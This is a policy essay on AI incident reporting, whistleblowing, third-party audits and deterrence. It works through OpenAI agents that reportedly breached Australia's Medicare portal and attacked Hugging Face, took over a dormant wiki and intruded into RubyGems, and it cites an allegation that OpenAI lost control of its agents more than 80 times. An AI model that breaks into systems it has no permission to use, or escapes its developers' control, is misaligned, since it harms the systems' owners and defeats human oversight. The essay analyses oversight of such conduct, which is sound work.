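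Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The last two rows are hypothetical and show when a report would have been due if the incident had counted as reportable and the reporting period had started when OpenAI recognized or recorded the breach.

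| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI recognizes or records it | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Victim knows of it | Email of 10 September, read on 11 September | Detected it during the attack |
| Public knows of it | 24 September | 16 July, attacker unknown; 21 July, OpenAI named |
| Report due under a 72-hour duty | 15 August | 23 July |
| Report due under a 15-day duty | 27 August | 4 August |

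Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own. The company announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July without realizing that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI realized this on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day, sooner than either state's deadline would have required.

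A reporting duty would thus not have brought the breach to light any sooner. It might have given the state a fuller account, but the breach was already public because the victim was a technically sophisticated company that had noticed it and was willing to disclose it.

The Medicare breach had no such victim. OpenAI took 54 days to record it, and did so only through a review of past agent activity. It took another 29 days to tell Australia. It emailed an address where the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it on 19 September. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until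 a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI finding the breach and reporting it. If they had applied, California's rule would have cut that time by two weeks and New York's by almost four. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, or the nine days the news took to get from an inbox to the people responsible for AI. California's law, SB 53, would also have sent the report to the state's government instead of Australia's. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay. A duty to notify the owner of the affected system would have helped him more than a faster report to California.

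Such a deadline also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. A company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report and broken no deadline. The remedy is a duty to monitor. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI itself as asking for mandatory monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach too. If the state also required developers to report what the monitoring finds, it would learn of such cases whether or not anyone was hurt.

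California may be moving toward ongoing oversight of developers, which is among the recommendations for further legislation it published on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### When disclosure is voluntary

OpenAI has meanwhile written its own rules. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track and disclose cases in which a model acts against its instructions or safety constraints. Employees can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed date, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This leaves the incidents that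 matter most to a regulator without a deadline, since OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026).

OpenAI's record before September also suggests that voluntary disclosure often comes after a problem has already become public. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, and the public found out from Reuters. OpenAI said afterwards that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had made it public.

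OpenAI has disclosed more than the law required, and more than most of its competitors. If a developer discloses little or nothing, its agents may behave better, it may monitor them less, or it may not report what it finds. Outsiders can't tell which. A purely voluntary system therefore tends to embarrass the companies that monitor their agents most closely and report the most.

### Employees who speak up

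Employees can reveal what published documents leave out, such as a test that managers stopped early or a warning they ignored. California's general labor law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, because of SB 53, they can now also tell the authorities that a developer broke its own framework, made misleading statements about it, or failed to report a critical safety incident. Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

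Large developers must also give these safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and every quarter it must tell the board about the disclosures and its responses. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning, or for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had read the internal record of the Medicare breach on 12 August and wanted to tell California. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, so the company broke no reporting duty by keeping quiet. Opening some files of health statistics is also far from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The engineer's best hope of protection would have been general whistleblower law, on the theory that unauthorized access to a government computer is a crime, but it is uncertain how that applies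 to an agent that nobody told to break in. The narrow definition of an incident therefore frees the company from reporting and also makes it riskier for staff to report.

Contractors have even less protection, although frontier developers often hire them to attack or evaluate models before release. Luskin (2025) writes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out consultants and external auditors. A company that wanted to keep bad news internal without breaking the law could give its most sensitive testing to people on short contracts.

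The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI expects lawsuits for damages to deter companies more than the fine does, but according to Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm publication, whistleblowers can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. If that is right, an engineer who gives up years of salary and company stock may win the case without recovering most of that money.

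### Demanding the information

A regulator that can compel answers doesn't have to rely on developers to volunteer information. In October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and on 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint.

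If the allegation is accurate, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew of. The company counted the 80 cases itself, though, and they were not necessarily all successful attacks. No court had ruled on any of it when the suit was filed.

A regulator also learns little from a number alone. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with publicly available information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has.

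Whichever account is right, the dispute shows how a developer can respond to a demand while revealing little. It can read each request narrowly, redact heavily, and treat every follow-up as a new negotiation. The regulator struggles to object because it can't name a document it doesn't know exists. An employee can help by telling the regulator what to ask for. A duty to keep records in a set format would also help. If the law required each developer to log every case in which an agent reached a system it had no permission to use, the attorney general could ask for the log, and a missing entry would itself be a violation.

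A subpoena also usually follows a suspicion, and this one came about three months after the attack. The European Commission has an advantage because it can request documents and model access even if no accident has happened.

### Overload and secrecy

More reporting could overwhelm the agency that receives it. AI agents do unexpected things constantly, and OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. If developers had to report every oddity, officials would spend their time on trivial reports and miss the serious cases. Even the Medicare email, a single message from a well-known company, sat unread in a public inbox and then took more than a week to reach the AI specialists.

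The number of reports looks manageable if the reporting duty is broader than the present definition but narrower than "anything odd". If five developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, the agency would receive 400 reports, fewer than two per working day. It could require immediate notice when an agent enters someone else's system, accept a monthly list of the cases that stayed inside the company, and give developers a direct contact who knows what to do with a warning. Ziosi and coauthors, writing for Carnegie, count the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Sorting needs expert staff, but the agency would need them for any other use of the information too.

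Secrecy is a more serious concern. An incident report may contain trade secrets or details that attackers could use to repeat the breach. California therefore exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests. Legislators and the governor can see the incident reports, but companies may have redacted what they consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The public will see only anonymized annual summaries.

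This protects more than it needs to, because a security flaw is dangerous to publish only until somebody fixes it. OpenAI described the Medicare flaw to Services Australia on 10 September, the agency closed the portal on the 15th, and the public heard about it on the 24th. That is roughly the right order, but neither the company nor the government should control the date of publication. According to the tabled documents, a minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the agency's security chief wanted the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A statute could require publication a fixed number of days after the repair, with only the technical details removed.

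A confidential archive of incidents at every frontier developer would also attract thieves, and Australian agencies did not notice an intrusion into one of their systems until OpenAI told them. Both are reasons to limit what the regulator stores. The regulator needs to know what an agent did, whom it affected, when the developer noticed and what the developer changed. It can inspect the most sensitive technical evidence on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

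## When can outside auditors be trusted?

Few public agencies employ people who can judge the evidence that AI developers hand over, and legislators often give this work to private auditors. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, California is setting up a register and a credential for auditors, and six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026. Whether these audits produce reliable information depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

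### The conflict of interest

Suppose Halden, the invented company with the virus model, is choosing between two audit firms. One usually stops attacking a model's safeguards after a week. The other keeps going until it gets through or runs out of ideas. Halden hires the first. Nobody has lied, but the firm that finds less got the contract, and the other firm has learned that being thorough can lose it business.

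The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An accountant who offends one company can look for work at hundreds of others, but an auditor with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market each time it offends one.

Researchers have measured the same problem in credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The two agencies disagreed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Work by Bazerman and coauthors suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, in which case better incentives might not help much.

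### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that outside auditors help comes from factories in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat to change how auditors were chosen and paid, then measured how the auditors' reports and the factories' pollution changed.

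Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

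Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably never took them. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment lasted two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a treatment group, where they changed how audits worked in four ways. They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. From the start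 of the second year, auditors also knew that their pay would depend on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the same agencies took unannounced readings at a random sample of plants in both groups, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what the plants were actually releasing.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors tended to report values just under the limit, which looked more believable than very clean ones and probably attracted less attention. In the treatment group, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors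 with good ones. This counts against the gloomier view of auditors' psychology, at least for measurements this simple.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

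Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together and cannot say from the experiment how much each contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay improved reporting by itself. A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how the parts may fit together. Let *g* be what an auditor gains by pleasing the client, *q* the chance that someone repeats the check, *d* the chance that a repeat exposes a false report, and *L* what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays if

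*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Random assignment and central payment reduce *g*, since the plant can no longer dismiss an auditor it dislikes. Back-checks raise *q* from almost zero to 0.2. Paying auditors for accuracy raises *L*, and so does a decent fee, because an auditor with profitable work has more to lose. Raising only *q* or only *L* may achieve little. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

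### What carries over to AI

The rules for assigning and paying auditors carry over most easily because they don't depend on what the auditor measures. A public body could charge every large developer a fee, keep a list of qualified auditors and draw names from it. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

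Developers would have fair objections to a lottery. It might assign a firm that specializes in biology to test a model's hacking abilities, or give a stranger access to trade secrets and model weights. The public body could draw from a separate list for each specialty and let developers reject a name for a documented conflict or security problem. It should publish how often each developer does so, since a company that rejects four names in a row is in effect choosing its own auditor again.

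Random assignment also does less to keep auditors independent in a small market. An auditor has little reason to please any one of hundreds of plants, but if there are only five AI developers, the same firm may audit Halden again in two years, and its staff may hope for jobs there. Limits on staff moving between auditors and developers therefore matter more for AI than they did in Gujarat.

Back-checks only partly carry over to AI. Pollution has agreed units and a legal limit, and two technicians who sample the same chimney a week apart should get similar numbers. AI risk has no such measure. If one team concludes that Halden's safeguards are adequate and another disagrees, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have thought of a better way to test them. A repeat check is therefore much less likely to expose a dishonest auditor. If *d* fell from 1 to 0.25 and *q* stayed at 0.2,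 the auditor's loss would have to be more than 20 times the gain from pleasing the client, rather than 5 times.

However, much of an audit is factual, such as whether Halden ran every test it promised in its safety framework, or whether its incident log leaves out cases that appear in its internal messages. A second team can check these facts about as well as a technician can repeat a pollution reading. A regulator could therefore ask auditors to report their factual findings separately from their judgments, and could then back-check the findings. This would help less with disputes about what a framework means, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

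The second team would also need to examine what the first team saw. Because developers change their models often, they would have to keep a copy of the audited version and its records until the period for back-checks had passed.

Finally, pollution fell in Gujarat because the regulator received the reports and punished the worst plants. An honest AI audit may have no effect if it goes only to people who can't or won't make the company change.

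### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers the most detailed plan so far for auditing frontier developers. Under the plan, auditors would verify what companies claim and evaluate the companies' practices against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Several contributors work at organizations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if governments adopted the plan.

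The proposed audits would examine the whole company as well as its released products. A model that a developer uses only internally can cause harm, and so can poor security or a careless decision to release a model. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, a much wider range than the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

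Audits can differ greatly in how much they prove, so the plan includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit gives. A safe company could still have had only a shallow audit.

| Level | What the audit involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
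| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Goes further in the same direction, taking less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might attack the safeguards on Halden's virus model for a few weeks and report whether they held. The auditor would largely have to accept Halden's account of what its own testers had found. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview the testers and read their records, and might well learn that they gave up too early. But if Halden had deleted those records and coached its staff, even an AAL-2 audit could miss the deception.

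Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are beyond current technical and organizational abilities. For AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that Halden had supplied the same model its engineers use, that the logs were complete, and that no other model was running somewhere else. This would require ways to verify a company's records and computers without trusting the company. The plan calls for governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for the missing research, and for the leading companies to try out AAL-3 methods early. Until that succeeds, every audit of a frontier developer will rest partly on the assumption that the company isn't determined to deceive its auditors.

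Auditors would still need far more access than they usually get. Developers now negotiate a separate contract with each outside evaluator, and can heavily influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. The plan would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level of the audit. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

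AI systems change so quickly that an audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. This makes audits more useful but keeps the auditor in close and permanent contact with the client, which is what worried Bazerman.

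The plan is weaker on auditors' financial independence. It would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardize their contracts so that companies can't shop for favorable terms, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but its main recommendations don't include one. These rules would reduce *g* in the model above, but much less than Gujarat did when it stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

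### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates the auditors and imposes fines.

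Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board's creation left the basic conflict of interest in place. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates financial markets, testified in favor of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but that the proposal failed. They wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

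Oversight of auditors can also fail when they learn in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the oversight board, and some of its staff obtained the board's confidential lists of planned inspections. They then altered past audit work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million, partly for this.

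We can't tell from one scandal whether the board has improved audits overall. The firm's staff evidently cared about the inspections, since they cheated on them. But the case shows that inspections depend heavily on surprise. Surprise is hard to keep when the overseer and the firms hire from the same pool of experts, and that pool is much smaller in AI.

Gujarat's old system also suggests that formal powers are not enough. The regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certificate, but it rarely had reliable evidence of which auditors deserved it until back-checks were introduced. An overseer for AI auditors would have an advantage over both the PCAOB and Gujarat because it would handle perhaps a dozen audits a year. It could recheck some findings in every audit, raising *q* from 0.2 to 1, without auditors knowing in advance which findings it would test.

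### California's register and credential

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors who want the state to recognize their expertise. Auditors with that credential are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the text of the credential law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement. A developer that wants an audit will probably choose the auditor itself, and an IVO may accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. That condition bars a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but it doesn't address the worry that a strict auditor won't be hired again.

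Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The independence rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bar an auditor from having a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. An auditor also may not audit its own earlier work or assign someone who had a responsible role in the subject of the audit at the same company during the previous 12 months.

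The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops the individuals involved from seeking or accepting such a job while the audit is under way, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require objectivity and competence, so the exemption isn't necessarily a loophole. But a big accounting firm and a small AI testing laboratory may do the same work under different rules, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against the firm.

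A more serious problem is that the audit report goes to the company rather than the state. IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding, but it need not include what they found at any developer. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and the state can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor. California has required much more of auditors than of the companies they audit, but it hasn't required that the state receive every audit. Gujarat's regulator did, and that seems to have made the plants there cleaner.

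The scope of audits also narrowed before the law passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law. The enacted definition covers only the controls needed for compliance. Since SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, an auditor might confirm that Halden follows its plan without having to judge whether the plan is good.

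The credential's effect in court changed too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. An injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

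Mondaq (2026) finds the exact meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer, since the phrase doesn't limit relevance to favorable audits. A report listing unrepaired faults might be an injured person's best evidence. Developers may respond by repairing the faults or by not requesting audits.

Newsom brought forward some of the dates nine days after signing the laws. His executive order gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the law requires. The agency must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), about a year ahead of the original date. The order also asks agencies to advise whether the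 state should station auditors inside large developers' laboratories, and whether to require outside verification of those developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Either change would make the credential part of a real inspection system.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward the infrastructure for future audit requirements. That seems right, and it is reasonable to train and vet auditors before making audits compulsory, as long as the requirement eventually follows.

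### Illinois, the White House and the laboratories

Illinois made outside audits mandatory in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The law's rules against shared financial interests and fees that depend on the result only make sense if the state expects developers to pay their auditors, and presumably to choose them. Unlike in California, developers can't skip an audit they don't want, but they can still look for a lenient auditor.

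Requiring audits by law may even make auditor shopping worse. A company that buys an audit voluntarily may want to learn something or convince a skeptical customer, while one that buys it because the law requires it may only want the certificate, at the lowest price and with the least trouble. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and they sold for less than they cost to carry out.

The White House Accord commits companies to less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "self-policing". The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether its controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could find that Halden's warning message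 appears every time, as Halden designed it to, and give the controls a clean report. The findings go to the company's board committee, and the Accord doesn't give the government or the public a right to see them.

On 3 December 2026, officials met the six signatories and set dates. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committees to meet by then.

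These dates leave four weeks to find an auditor, which is enough to sign a contract but hardly enough to compare candidates or check them for conflicts. The companies will also choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards, when California has not yet published its criteria for IVOs, so they can't use the credential as a guide. Starting quickly still has some value, because developers and auditors will learn what access an audit needs. But if the first contracts limit what auditors can see or publish, later ones will probably copy those limits.

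Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to accept closer scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work with much the same access as its own staff. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could notice a canceled test or an unexplained gap in a log that a yearly visitor would easily miss. That access would help with the questions auditors are meant to answer at AAL-2.

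Working on site also gives developers more opportunities to influence evaluators. People who share an office with developers come to depend on them for information, and perhaps for friendship and their next job. Banks and nuclear plants have on-site inspectors too, but a public agency employs those inspectors and can move them elsewhere. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge can stay only as long as the company keeps its promise.

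| Arrangement | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Yes | Researchers, at random | A central pool |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | The developer |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, yearly | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not binding | The developer | Presumably the developer |
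| Embedded evaluators | Promised, but not binding | Presumably the developer | Unclear |

None of the AI arrangements includes the part of the Gujarat reform that is easiest to copy, but Illinois could still add it because its first audits are more than a year away. The legislature could let a state agency draw each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms and pay the auditor from a fee on developers. Halden could then no longer hire the firm that stops after a week. The agency could also hire a second firm to recheck a few factual findings from every audit, without saying in advance which ones. These changes wouldn't require agreement on how to measure AI risk.

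## What makes a company comply?

The Gujarat experiment suggests that honest audits help only if companies have a reason to act on the findings. Governments usually provide that reason with fines, but lawsuits, insurers, customers and the loss of a market can also make violations expensive.

### When a violation stops paying

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analyzed lawbreaking as a choice that people make when they expect to gain from it. In a simplified version for companies, a violation does not pay when

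*p* × *F* + *R* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the company, *F* is the fine, *R* is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers or reputation, and *G* is its gain from the violation. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*.

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion can gain $110 million, about one day's turnover, by skipping a safety test that its own framework requires. California can fine it at most $1 million for one violation. Even if punishment is certain, the company comes out $109 million ahead, so only *R* could deter it. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion for the same company, which is enough to deter it once *p* exceeds about 9% (110/1,200).

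The more a company gains by breaking a rule, the higher the chance of punishment must be to deter it. Halden, the invented company with the virus model, would lose $200 million by following its plan to hold the model back for two months. If Halden had this turnover, *p* would have to exceed 17%. If the gain were more than $1.2 billion, Halden could pay the maximum European fine every time and still profit.

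Nine percent is harder to reach than it may look, because the authorities have to discover the violation, prove it and decide to act. If they manage each of these half the time, *p* is only 12.5%. A vaguely worded framework makes proof harder, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests, and poor records make discovery harder.

Becker also considered the harm to everyone else. If a violation causes harm *H*, the expected penalty equals the harm only when the fine is *H*/*p*. Suppose a violation causes $1 billion in property damage, the threshold for a catastrophe in the state laws, and the authorities punish one such violation in ten. The fine would have to be $10 billion. A cap of 3% of turnover allows a fine that large only for companies with turnover above about $330 billion.

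### What the formula leaves out

A regulator can rarely estimate *G* well. Turnover isn't profit, and a company that releases a model one day early gains less than a full day's sales. But a company that beats its rivals to a better model may gain far more than a day's sales.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine as equivalent to a certain fine of $10 million. Huge fines can therefore tempt governments, because they cost less than hiring investigators. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on crime and found much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that severe punishment does. This evidence concerns individuals, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks less emotionally. Still, judges and politicians hesitate to impose enormous fines, so a company may reasonably doubt that it would have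 to pay one.

The people who make a company's decisions can also have different incentives from the company itself. A manager at Halden who skips a test may collect a bonus for the launch and leave before the company is fined. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by making chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports. A legislature could likewise require an AI developer's chief executive to personally certify that the company followed its safety framework.

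A small fine can even increase the behavior it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centers and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. AI developers are very different from parents, but a company could likewise treat a $1 million fine as the price of an early release.

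Finally, many failures are unintentional. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. A fine can still influence how much a company spends on preventing accidents, and *G* is then the money it saves by building weaker containment. But a fine does nothing about a weakness nobody in the company has noticed.

### Promises without penalties

Under a voluntary commitment, *F* is zero, so compliance depends entirely on *R* and the company's own convictions. The best available test of whether this works is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, and scores what the companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024.

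The companies had made eight commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For example, one indicator was whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then searched for evidence on all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They gave a company a 1 if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described and a 0 otherwise, ignoring press reports and leaks.

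The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. The worst results were for securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

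A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may protect its weights well but withhold the details to keep them from attackers, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed the company's behavior, because it might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments or telling the public about them.

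The differences between companies' scores still suggest that reputation affects compliance. The companies at the top sell themselves as responsible developers of frontier models and attract the most public attention, so they have the most reputation to lose. Reputation probably puts less pressure on a company whose customers hardly think of it as an AI developer. It also gives companies little reason to adopt safeguards that outsiders can't see, which may partly explain the scores on weight security.

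Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, state what evidence would show a company had met it, suit the kind of company that signs, and let the public verify the results, for instance through a report six months later. The 2026 White House Accord still doesn't provide for public verification. The older promises have one advantage in robustness, because they remained in place after the government rescinded its executive order on AI. But they carried no penalty, so companies had little reason to withdraw.

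### What an inspection changes

A government that can't raise fines can still raise *p* by inspecting more often. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured the effect of inspections in California. The state's safety agency had randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, and the study compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

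Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspected companies showed no sign of losing jobs or sales, or of being more likely to close. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for American meat plants, because inspectors didn't choose the workplaces that looked worst or were about to improve anyway.

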